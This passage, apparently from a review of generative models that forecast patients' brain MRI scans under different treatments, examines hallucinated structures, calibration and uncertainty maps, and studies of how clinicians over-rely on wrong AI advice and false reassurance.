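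Software that converts one type of medical image into another can also erase structures. Developers often train it by rewarding output that resembles the collection of target images as a whole. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) cites work by Cohen and colleagues showing that this can make the software invent features. The same reward can favour removing a tumour from a patient's image, because if tumours are rare in the target collection, an image without one is more typical.

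Experts can't be relied on to spot such errors by eye. Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGen*, inserted false structures into 1,450 brain images, making two versions of each. Two experts who were asked to tell altered images from ordinary reconstructions were right 50.5 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Standard image-quality scores did little better, even though they are calculated by comparison with the true image. When the false structures were consistent with the scanner data, the area under the curve was 0.51 for PSNR and 0.40 for structural similarity, where 0.5 is guessing. The falsified images therefore tended to get better structural similarity scores than the ordinary reconstructions.

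Kim and colleagues also trained a detector that does not need the true image. It compares the software's output with the low-quality scan used to produce it, and scored 0.73 on real failures. A forecast cannot be checked this way because there is no scan, even a low-quality one, from the future date.

Glioma forecasts show similar errors. When Wang and colleagues compared Brain-WM with competing models, they found that TaDiff predicted tumour growth into the surgical cavity of a patient whose real scan showed none there. In a second patient, another model, MedWM, filled the whole cavity with tumour. In a third, TaDiff predicted substantial growth over three days. A false sign of recurrence could easily lead to unnecessary treatment.

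Wang and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the strengths of their own model, and they retrained the competitors themselves, so the examples can't show how often each system fails. But they do show that the scores can miss important errors. One of the models sometimes invents invasive tumour, yet their average structural similarity on T2-FLAIR images was almost the same, at 0.844 for TaDiff and 0.852 for Brain-WM.

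Comparing treatments adds another source of error, because changing the input can alter parts of the generated brain that should stay the same. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested six generators by changing the requested volume of particular brain regions. The models changed those regions successfully but were less good at preserving the others. If treatment-conditioned models behave the same way, some of the differences between scans generated for different treatments will be model errors.

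### Three sources of uncertainty

A forecast can also be wrong even when the model is perfect. Suppose 30 percent of patients like the woman with multiple sclerosis develop a new lesion on interferon. A perfect model would show a new lesion in about 30 of 100 generated scans. If her neurologist generates only one, it will probably be clean, and it will look just as certain as a scan for a patient whose risk is 1 percent.

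Running the model many times reveals this kind of uncertainty, which comes from the range of futures the model can generate for one patient. Favero and colleagues rightly call the variation among samples a feature rather than a flaw.

Uncertainty also comes from the model itself, because its predictions depend on which patients it was trained on. Huisman and colleagues trained theirs on 21 patients, and a different 21 might have produced a model that predicts less swelling or faster growth. Repeated runs of one model can't measure this uncertainty, because they share the model's mistakes and can all agree on a wrong prediction. Developers can measure it by training several models on different selections of patients and comparing their predictions.

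The patient or treatment may also be unlike anything in the training data, as an operation after radiotherapy would be for the Amsterdam 2D model. Running a model repeatedly or comparing several models won't reliably reveal this, because models trained on the same kind of patient may all extrapolate in the same way. To detect such cases, the software has to compare the input with its training data before it generates anything.

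Even an ordinary change of hospital can increase a model's error. On patients from outside institutions, Brain-WM's squared error, adjusted for image brightness, was 61 to 95 percent higher than on internal patients, depending on the type of MRI, but its structural similarity fell by only 0.04 to 0.06.

### What a heatmap of 100 samples shows

Favero and colleagues generated 100 lesion maps for one patient and combined them into a heatmap showing how often a lesion appeared at each point. The area of highest probability overlapped with lesions the patient later developed. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single patient, and the lesions were in the white matter around the ventricles, where multiple sclerosis often causes lesions, so a map of typical lesion locations might have overlapped with them too.

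The model predicts the location of new lesions better than a guess based on population rates. When it predicted a new lesion somewhere in a patient's white matter, it was right 54 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the guess. It missed 37 percent of the patients who developed one there.

A heatmap also doesn't show whether lesions tend to occur together. Suppose each of ten sites shows a 10 percent chance of a lesion, based on 100 samples. Every sample might contain one lesion, at varying sites, or 10 samples might contain lesions at all ten sites and the other 90 none. The heatmaps would be identical, but the patient's predicted chance of having any new lesion would be 100 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second. A neurologist choosing a drug needs that overall chance, which the software can obtain by counting the samples with at least one lesion.

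If 30 of 100 samples contain a lesion, the share of similar patients who develop one may still be different. Samples also often vary too little to reflect the real uncertainty. *Forecasting Brain Tracer Distribution from Pre-Contrast MRI* (2026) tested this with a flow-based model that predicts how a tracer spreads through the brain, using ten samples to calculate an average and a standard deviation for every voxel. If the variation among samples had been accurate and followed a bell curve, the true value would have been within one standard deviation of the average at about 68 percent of voxels. It was within that range at only 23 percent.

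The spread in that experiment also depended on how much random variation the researchers added to the model's starting point. In a treatment model, guidance strength also affects the spread, since stronger guidance makes the samples more alike without adding any information about the patient.

### Percentages from artificially balanced data

A model is calibrated if events it gives a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. Models often lose calibration when developers balance the training data. If few patients have new lesions, a model can do well in training by drawing none, so developers train it on equal numbers of patients with and without new lesions. New lesions are then more common in the training data than among real patients.

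If the balancing changed nothing except that proportion, a simple formula corrects the model's probability $p$:

$$\frac{p_{\text{corrected}}}{1-p_{\text{corrected}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the real proportion of patients with new lesions. A model trained on a 50:50 mix gives a patient a 50 percent chance of new lesions when it has no useful information about them. If the real proportion is 1.5 percent, as in the second year on ocrelizumab, the corrected chance is 1.5 percent. The table applies the formula to both drugs the woman is considering.

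| Model's uncorrected probability | Corrected for ocrelizumab (1.5% have new lesions) | Corrected for interferon (33.7% have new lesions) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 34% |
| 80% | 6% | 67% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% |

Favero and colleagues trained the patient-specific part of their model on a set balanced between active and inactive patients, but they don't state whether they balanced it within each drug group or only overall. If they balanced it overall by dropping inactive patients at random, their published activity rates imply that the share of active patients rose from 1.5 to about 3 percent for ocrelizumab and from 34 to about 51 percent for interferon. If they balanced it within each group, the share was 50 percent for every drug, and this stage of training would have taught the model that all the drugs work equally well.

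The model evidently kept some of the difference between drugs, since the example images show fewer lesions on stronger drugs. The underlying network learned from unbalanced data in the first stage, but the team also gave lesion areas ten times the normal weight, which could push predictions back up. They report no check of calibration, so a neurologist can't convert the share of samples with lesions into a risk for the patient.

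The area under the curve would not reveal this problem because it measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk, so doubling every predicted risk would leave it unchanged. Among patients on ocrelizumab, the model's area under the curve was 0.868, but its average precision, which reflects how many of the patients it flags have new lesions, was 0.083. Because so few of these patients have new lesions, most warnings are false even when the ranking is good.

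Developers can correct calibration using a separate group of patients in whom lesions are as common as in real life. They compare the predicted risks with the actual outcomes and adjust the predictions to match. This is feasible for interferon, but so few patients in the ocrelizumab group have new lesions that its calibration would remain very uncertain.

### Accuracy over time and by treatment

Predictions also get worse the further ahead they reach. Wang and colleagues compared Brain-WM's tumour volumes with the real ones and found that the correlation fell steadily from 0.810 for scans up to 90 days ahead to 0.551 for scans more than 360 days ahead. The model's volumes therefore account for 66 percent of the variation in real tumour volume at the shortest range and 30 percent at the longest (the squares of the correlations).

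Accuracy also varied with treatment. The correlation was lowest for the two most drastic treatments, at 0.61 after surgery and 0.67 after chemoradiotherapy, compared with 0.80 under active monitoring. Wang and colleagues attribute the chemoradiotherapy result to mixed signals on the scan, including pseudoprogression. A doctor who uses the model to compare surgery with monitoring is therefore comparing a less accurate prediction with a more accurate one.

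Even the best of these correlations is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Large tumours tend to stay larger than small ones, so a forecast of no change would also correlate with the real volumes. A model that predicted every tumour at half its true volume would have a perfect correlation. The predicted volumes also come from a part of the network that outlines the tumour while the scan is being generated, so they don't measure the tumour in the finished scan.

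Huisman and colleagues likewise report that their predictions of the tumour area can be inaccurate, especially long after baseline. Their model also overestimates fluid by about 3 percent on average, and by more in later scans, so it may exaggerate how much the brain will shrink. Users can't see these errors, because a scan generated for day 400 is as sharp as one for day 60.

### Maps of where a scan may be wrong

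One remedy is an uncertainty map, which colours each part of a generated scan according to how likely it is to be wrong. In *Is Your Uncertainty Map Wrong, or Is Its Target?*, Ribas and Oliveras Tous (2026) tested a common type of map, based on how strongly each voxel of the model's output depends on the noise in its input. Developers normally approximate this dependence because calculating it exactly takes a lot of computing power, but Ribas and Oliveras Tous calculated it exactly for six image generators, in 14 combinations of generator and image collection.

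In four of the 14, the map tended to mark the more accurate areas as more doubtful. The effect was weak, with a correlation of −0.13 at worst, and all four cases involved models of everyday photographs rather than medical scans. It disappeared when the researchers tested the same models on images those models had generated. Developers who check their maps only on generated images could therefore miss the problem.

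The researchers then tried an uncertainty map that needs less computation, using brain scans from a study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease, with 211 pairs of baseline and follow-up scans. Their method adds noise to the predicted scan 15 times and measures how much the network's response varies at each voxel. Within brain tissue, the correlation between the map's ranking and the real errors was 0.349, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. In the tenth of the tissue that had changed most between the two visits, it was only 0.128. A map based on 20 complete runs of the model did about the same there, at 0.133.

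Doctors generate a future scan to see what will change, but both maps are least informative where the change occurs. One possible reason is that a model can be wrong while showing low uncertainty. If it has learned that a lesion is unlikely, it will leave the lesion out of nearly every sample, and the map will show low uncertainty at that spot. Mai and colleagues describe the same danger in reconstruction, where software that removes a lesion with high confidence also shows low uncertainty where the lesion was.

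An uncertainty map can also add to false trust. In an early test on lung scans, a faulty version of the new method produced a smooth, plausible map whose correlation with the real errors was 0.004. Ribas and Oliveras Tous warn that such maps are persuasive because they look quantitative. They describe theirs as a ranking, not a calibrated probability, and say that nobody should use it for clinical decisions.

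### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction offers a firmer guarantee, but for a number such as tumour volume rather than for an image. Suppose a developer tests a model that predicts tumour volume on 99 patients who were not in its training data and have had their follow-up scans. The developer ranks the 99 errors from smallest to largest and finds that the 90th is 6 millilitres. For the next patient, the software reports the predicted volume plus or minus 6 millilitres. Across many such patients, at least 90 percent of these ranges will contain the true volume even if the model is poor, although a poor model's ranges will be wide.

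The guarantee holds on average across patients. If nine in ten patients have slow-growing tumours that the model predicts well, the ranges could meet the guarantee by being right for all of them and wrong for everyone with a fast-growing tumour. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Memmesheimer, Heuveline and Hesser, 2025) explains that no method can guarantee 90 percent for every type of patient without further assumptions. It also reports that about 1,000 patients are often enough to set the ranges reliably. A 90 percent range needs at least nine patients, and the test group for the Amsterdam 2D model had two.

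The method also assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the patients used to set the ranges. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) applies the method to measurements from real scans to decide when a scanner has gathered enough data. In this setting, researchers can check the assumption by comparing the ranges with complete scans.

The assumption usually fails for counterfactual predictions, because patients who received a treatment often differ from those being considered for it. Researchers can compensate by giving more weight to past patients who resemble the new one. *Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference* (2025) describes how Lei and Candès used this idea to build ranges for the outcome of a treatment a patient did not receive. Its own method adds outcomes from a generative model to the real ones, which helps when few patients have had the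 treatment.

These ranges depend on the same conditions as any other estimate of a treatment effect. If the data omit a factor that influenced the choice of treatment, such as frailty, weighting cannot correct for it, and the ranges may contain the true value less often than stated. *DoubleGen* (2025) adjusts the generator itself for confounding, but it also requires data on every important factor in that choice.

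The information can also be missing where doctors use the tool, for example when the hospital that supplied the training data recorded frailty but the clinic running the model does not. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (Barnatchez, 2026) shows how to keep the ranges valid then, provided the training data are complete.

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems. Researchers could use data from the OPERA trials to calculate a valid range for the number of new lesions on each drug, for patients like those in the trials. Suppose the woman's 95 percent ranges were 0 to 6 new lesions on interferon and 0 to 1 on ocrelizumab. She might then have anything from one lesion fewer to six more on interferon than on ocrelizumab, and a range combined in this way would contain the true difference for at least 90 percent of patients.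 A pair of generated scans might show three lesions on one drug and none on the other, which is only one of the possibilities within that range.

The Amsterdam 2D model learned from scans of Oslo patients who all had the standard treatment, so there are no measured errors for a radiation dose 20 percent higher or lower. The model will still draw a scan of the man with glioblastoma at either dose, but without further assumptions, the only range that conformal prediction can guarantee for him is one with no upper limit.

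## How clinicians respond to wrong machine advice and to medical images

An error in a generated scan harms a patient only if someone acts on it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave clinicians wrong generated treatment trajectories and recorded their decisions. The closest evidence comes from other tasks, mostly ones in which radiologists received wrong advice about a scan they could see for themselves. Many followed the advice, but the number varied with their experience and with how easily they could check it.

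### Readers who followed wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists were told came from a new AI system, but the suggestions were simulated. The first ten were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. On those 12, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 19.8 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8 percent and the most experienced 45.5 percent. When the suggestion was right, all three groups chose correctly about 80 percent of the time.

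These figures are too high to apply to a clinic. As Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, 12 errors in 40 cases is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. The drop is also measured against cases where the suggestion was right, so it combines the harm of bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice. In addition, the readers were interpreting breast images rather than brain images.

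In a later experiment, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in arteries that can burst, on 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half the cases, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm. The three trainees recommended 9 follow-up MRI scans for these harmless findings without the software and 21 with it. The three most experienced neuroradiologists recommended slightly fewer with it.

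Software can also mislead by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the software missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 to 39 percent. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they also looked less at those cases. The study was small and deliberately included many errors. But a generated scan with no new lesions resembles a missing prompt, since it gives the neurologist no particular spot to worry about.

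In these experiments, readers judged what an image showed. A treatment trajectory is meant to influence what a doctor does next, and one experiment suggests that wrong advice may affect such decisions more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (October 2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Half of the estimates agreed with the experts' view and the rest were far off. The residents classified each case and chose the next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening. Wrong estimates lowered the share of correct next steps from 84.0 to 67.3 percent. The share of correct classifications fell less, from 72.7 to 62.0 percent, and that drop could have been due to chance. When the AI gave a low risk for a cancer,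 junior residents chose the right next step 48 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent when it gave a high risk.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used data from 2021 to study 94 radiographers, 54 of them students, rather than doctors. Each participant judged three bone X-ray examinations from a pool of 21. They first judged the images unaided, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw its verdict with a percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and it gave one wrong verdict with 99.3 percent confidence. Students changed their minds more often than qualified radiographers did.

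The four experiments measured different things, but each compared less experienced readers with more experienced ones.

| Experiment | What the percentages measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct categories, with right and then wrong advice | 79.7 → 19.8 | 82.3 → 45.5 |
| Kim, Schramm and colleagues | Harmless findings rated as certainly not aneurysms, without and then with false AI marks | 63.3 → 23.3 | 63.3 → 63.3 |
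| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct next steps, with right and then wrong estimates | 77.3 → 45.3 | 90.7 → 89.3 |
| Rainey and colleagues | Correct diagnoses, before and then after wrong AI feedback | 59.0 → 49.4 | 68.6 → 64.3 |

Experience helps, although the most experienced group in the aneurysm study was only three people. It is less clear that experience would help with generated trajectories. A senior neuroradiologist knows what vessel loops look like from seeing thousands of them, but no neurologist has spent years comparing generated scans with what later happened to the patients.

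General training in AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received ordinary suggestions from a language model, while others received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped at all.

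### How much of the error is over-reliance

A doctor who agrees with a wrong machine diagnosis might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, compared consultations in which physicians saw a wrong AI diagnosis with consultations in which the software hid it. Physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9 percent) when they saw it and in 19 of 47 (40.4 percent) when they did not.

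The comparison suggests that the AI was responsible for perhaps a third of the 29 errors in the first group, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. If the researchers had tested only the first group, they might have blamed the AI for all 29. A test of generated trajectories would need a similar comparison, because some neurologists would choose interferon for the 34-year-old woman whether or not they saw a clean scan.

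In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. A wrong generated scan might therefore do no more damage than a wrong opinion from a respected colleague, but physicians can usually ask a colleague what the opinion is based on.

### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

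Developers often hope that explanations will help doctors notice when a model is wrong. For images, the explanation is usually a heatmap or a box around the suspicious area. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88 percent considered it important for AI to explain its diagnosis. Their favourite format was a box on the image together with a written report. But across all the formats tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

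*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a larger study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they received advice and explanations from a deliberately biased model. The explanations failed as a safeguard, since they did not help clinicians recognise the bias. The drop doesn't show that the explanations did harm, because it combines their effect with that of the advice.

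Other experiments are more favourable. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes work by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI highlighted the relevant areas than when it gave only its answer. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The highlighting shows radiologists where to look, so they can examine the area themselves.

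The heatmaps in Rainey and colleagues' study did not have this effect. On X-rays that showed an injury or disease, accuracy fell from 66 percent unaided to 58 percent with the heatmap, then rose to 72 percent once participants saw the AI's verdict. A poor model's heatmap may point to the wrong place. Fregosi's *How to Explain in XAI* cites research in which misleading explanations worsened decisions even when the AI's recommendation was correct.

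Fregosi also reports that well-calibrated confidence scores reduced both blind acceptance and stubborn rejection, while poorly calibrated scores misled people. This matters for the multiple sclerosis lesion model because nobody has published a check of its calibration. Showing a neurologist that 90 of 100 generated scans are clean could worsen the neurologist's judgment if the true chance of a clean scan is 65 percent.

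Doctors may not notice how much an explanation of AI advice has influenced them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which the type of explanation changed how much radiologists relied on AI, largely without their noticing. It also cites an earlier finding by Gaube and colleagues that clinicians could say they were sceptical of AI advice and still follow it. A hospital therefore can't measure over-reliance by asking its neurologists whether they trust the software.

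Advice can also change a doctor's confidence without changing the decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI's opinion. They sometimes changed their BI-RADS category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Similarly, a neurologist who already favours interferon could choose it with less doubt after seeing a clean generated scan.

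### What-if images as explanations

Some researchers explain a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories such as healthy and diseased, by altering a medical image until the classifier puts it in a different category. They then show a doctor what had to change. They call the altered image a counterfactual image. It shows what the classifier responds to, not how the patient would fare on another drug, which is what a counterfactual prediction of treatment estimates.

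CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* warns that clinicians may mistake the causes of a model's output for causes of the disease. It gives the example of a brain-tumour classifier that reached the right answer based on the patient's eyeball. A doctor would not conclude that the eyeball caused the tumour, but could miss a more plausible error. If the software highlights low blood pressure as the basis for a sepsis prediction, a doctor may take this as evidence that sepsis has already lowered the patient's blood pressure.

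A doctor might make the same mistake with the coloured difference maps from the Amsterdam glioma model, reading them as a map of what extra radiation would do to the patient. A red patch beside the tumour would look especially convincing because radiation damage is likely there.

There is little evidence on whether what-if images help clinicians. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) presents a method for making them, intended for clinicians who want to understand how a model fails. It does not test whether clinicians find the images useful, leaving that to future work.

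### Whether pictures persuade more than numbers

A famous set of experiments once supported the intuition that a picture of a brain is more persuasive than a number. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) asked 156 students to read short articles about invented brain research. Each article contained faulty reasoning, such as the claim that watching television improves arithmetic because both activate the same part of the brain. Students rated the reasoning higher when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture.

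In a second experiment, with 128 students, brain images did slightly better than equally colourful maps of brain activity that looked less like a brain, though the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance on a two-sided test. A third experiment used a real news article about detecting lies with brain scans. Its 108 students agreed more with the article's conclusion when a brain image accompanied it. McCabe and Castel described all these effects as small to medium.

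Other writers made much stronger claims about the persuasive effect of brain images, but the effect largely disappeared when the research was repeated. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the third experiment ten times with 1,971 people. When they combined their results with the original data, adding a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.26 in the original experiment, and the true effect could have been zero. Hook, who ran similar experiments with Farah, told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that brain images on their own also have little extra effect on jurors.

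Michael and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which readers rated bad explanations of psychological findings. Adding irrelevant neuroscience language raised the ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. A fluent written report next to a generated scan might therefore deserve as much suspicion as the scan.

The replications don't rule out every effect of pictures. Michael and colleagues did not repeat the first two experiments, in which each student saw several kinds of image and could compare them. Pictures can also make a statement seem true even when they give no evidence for it. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes a study by Newman and colleagues in which people were more likely to believe a trivia claim when a photograph of its subject appeared beside it, such as a photograph of macadamia nuts beside a claim about their botanical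 family.

These studies don't establish what a neurologist would do. The participants were mostly students and members of the public, and the pictures only illustrated a claim already made in the text, whereas in a generated trajectory the picture is itself the forecast. Nobody seems to have run the relevant experiment, which would give one group of neurologists a generated scan and another group the same forecast as a percentage, then compare their decisions.

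The closest evidence suggests, if anything, that images are less persuasive than text. In Rainey and colleagues' study, students said that the heatmap had changed their minds 23.5 percent of the time and the written verdict 32.7 percent of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because the heatmap did not state a diagnosis and the verdict always came later. But Dusunceli Atman and colleagues badly misled junior residents with a wrong percentage and text, without showing any image. The case against generated scans should not depend on brain images being especially persuasive. A stronger objection is that a single scan leaves out the probability, which the doctor needs.

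### Telling generated scans from real ones

Radiologists often can't tell a generated image from a real one. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two experienced neuroradiologists tried to distinguish real from synthetic MRI scans of patients with tumours of the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain. Their accuracy was 48.7 and 52.0 percent, no better than chance. They called most images real and recognised only about 19 percent of the synthetic ones.

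The results are similar elsewhere in the body. *FreeTumor* (2025) describes software that adds artificial tumours to CT scans. In a test with 13 radiologists, more than half took 28 of the 45 artificial tumours for real. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that radiologists also had trouble spotting AI-generated X-rays. According to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, years of experience did not help.

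How realistic generated images look depends on the method. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, gastroenterologists recognised almost all the images from CycleGAN, an older type of generator, as AI-generated, but mistook more than three quarters of the diffusion-generated images for real photographs or edited versions of them. Diffusion is also the usual method for generating treatment trajectories.

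These tests show that a generated image gives little visible sign of its origin, so doctors can't judge from its appearance how much to trust it. The tests do not show that a treatment simulator would deceive a neurologist, who would know that the scan was generated.

Radiologists in the X-ray study identified medical findings equally well in real and fake images, with about 92 percent accuracy, so generated images are evidently easy to read in the ordinary way. A neurologist could measure a tumour on a generated scan, apply the usual rules for progression and reach a precise conclusion, even though that tumour was only one of many the model might have generated.

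### Help that works and advice that doctors ignore

Research on wrong advice gives a one-sided picture because researchers deliberately include many errors. Even in the aneurysm study, the software improved the readings overall. The radiologists found 97 percent of the aneurysms with it and 88 percent without it, and they took 136 seconds per case instead of 179. The trainees, who were most easily misled by false marks, also gained the most, improving from 69 percent of the aneurysms found to all of them.

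The strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other, and the radiologists' workload was 44 percent lower with AI support. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common in the AI-supported group, which makes it less likely that the software caused radiologists to miss dangerous tumours.

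Stroke doctors have benefited from AI support too. *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* tested 21 British clinicians on 20 cases, half of which had a blockage in a large brain artery. With AI support, they detected blockages more accurately, more quickly and with more confidence, though their diagnoses did not change significantly. *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* reports that AI also helped physicians score early stroke damage on CT, raising the area under the curve from 0.67 to 0.90 and cutting reading time from 131 to 33 seconds.

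Doctors can also fail to use advice that is right. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half could consult the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it. The model alone scored 92 percent. The researchers suggested that some doctors had asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but did not test either explanation.

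*CATalyze-AI*, a 2026 study in a stroke network, found that an AI triage tool did not speed up decisions to transfer patients for thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from a blocked artery. Of the patients whom the tool rated as unlikely to have a major blockage, 26 to 29 percent had the procedure anyway. This could mean that doctors sensibly overruled a fallible tool, which they could do because scans of the patient's arteries were available. The study was not designed to measure reliance, so it can't show how often doctors ignored the tool when it was right.

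### Why a forecast is harder to check

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when doctors can check it with little effort. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can check it by looking at that spot. Checking a complicated diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so the doctor can't easily tell which answers to accept. This would explain both the success in breast screening and the disappointing result with GPT-4, but no trial has tested the idea.

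If it is right, generated treatment trajectories are among the hard cases. The radiologist could see that the aneurysm software had marked a harmless loop by following the vessel through the neighbouring slices. But when a model predicts that the woman with multiple sclerosis will have no new lesions on interferon, nothing on her current scan can prove it wrong, because a lesion that will appear in 18 months has not formed yet.

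Her neurologist can still reject the scan if it has obvious errors in the anatomy, and can ask whether a clean result is plausible for someone with her history. But a clean scan on interferon is plausible for most patients, since about two thirds had no new lesions in the second year of the trials. The prediction would therefore pass that check whether or not it reflects anything specific to her.

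Doctors also learn when to trust a tool by finding out when it was wrong. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within days, but a neurologist would wait a year or more for the next scan and would never see how the patient would have done on a different treatment. Even quick feedback may not reveal a poor model. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone tested it independently. An analysis of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two thirds of cases. Doctors had seen its alerts one patient at a time, so they could learn little about its overall accuracy.

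The neurologist's own forecast may be the best available check on a generated one, but regular use of the software could make the neurologist's forecasts less reliable. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. Before their hospitals introduced AI, they found growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. Different patients or seasonal changes might explain the drop. If the endoscopists had lost skill, neurologists who routinely consult generated scans could also lose some of their ability to judge a patient's prospects without them.

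Even a neurologist who doubts a forecast may feel unable to reject it. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up anything the software marked, even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear about a positive AI result, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. A doctor can order another scan to check a suspected aneurysm, but a neurologist who disagrees with a generated trajectory has no such option and would have to defend their judgement against a detailed picture of the patient's brain.

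## How false reassurance changes treatment and follow-up

Suppose the neurologist accepts the clean scan the model generated for the woman on interferon. The value of that scan depends on how often patients with a clean forecast develop lesions anyway. Favero and colleagues don't report this figure, but it follows from their results for the brain's white matter, where most lesions form.

### How often a clean forecast is wrong

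About 33 percent of the patients in the training data had a new or enlarging white-matter lesion in the second year. In the test group, the model identified 62.9 percent of such patients (its recall), and 53.7 percent of its warnings were correct (its precision). At these rates, about 330 of 1,000 patients would have such a lesion. The model would identify about 208 of them and miss about 122, and it would give false warnings for about 179 other patients.

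| Forecast | Develop a lesion | Develop none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesion | 122 | 491 | 613 |
| Lesion | 208 | 179 | 387 |
| All patients | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Of the 613 patients with a clean forecast, 122 develop a lesion. The residual risk, meaning the probability of the bad outcome that remains after a reassuring scan, is therefore about 20 percent. As a formula, with $\pi$ for the share of all patients who develop a lesion, $R$ for recall and $P$ for precision, it is

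$$r = \frac{\pi(1-R)}{1-\pi R/P}$$

A forecast of no lesion is informative, since each patient's estimated risk would be 33 percent without the model, but one in five patients with such a forecast still develops a lesion. Conversely, 179 of the 387 patients with a predicted lesion develop none.

The 20 percent figure is rough because the numbers behind it are small. The test group had about 213 samples. About 130 of these would have had a clean forecast, and 26 of those 130 would have had a lesion. The true residual risk could easily be anywhere from 14 to 27 percent.

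The 20 percent error rate among clean forecasts is also an average over six treatments, and the woman is asking only about interferon. More than a quarter of the patients took ocrelizumab, and hardly any of them developed lesions. If the model gave all of them clean forecasts, they would account for about 270 of the 613 clean forecasts but only four of the 122 errors. The other five treatments would then have 118 errors among 343 clean forecasts, or 34 percent. Those five include placebo, on which lesions are common, so the residual risk on interferon is probably between 20 and 34 percent.

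Accuracy also differs between parts of the brain. For the cortex, the brain's outer layer, recall was 56.2 percent and precision 36.7 percent. About 10 percent of the training patients had a new lesion there, which gives a residual risk of 5 percent. The paper's other scores imply that the share was nearer 15 percent in the test group, which would raise the risk to about 8 percent. A generated scan with no new lesions is therefore more reliable for the cortex than for white matter, mainly because cortical lesions are rarer, but a clinician can't see this difference on the scan.

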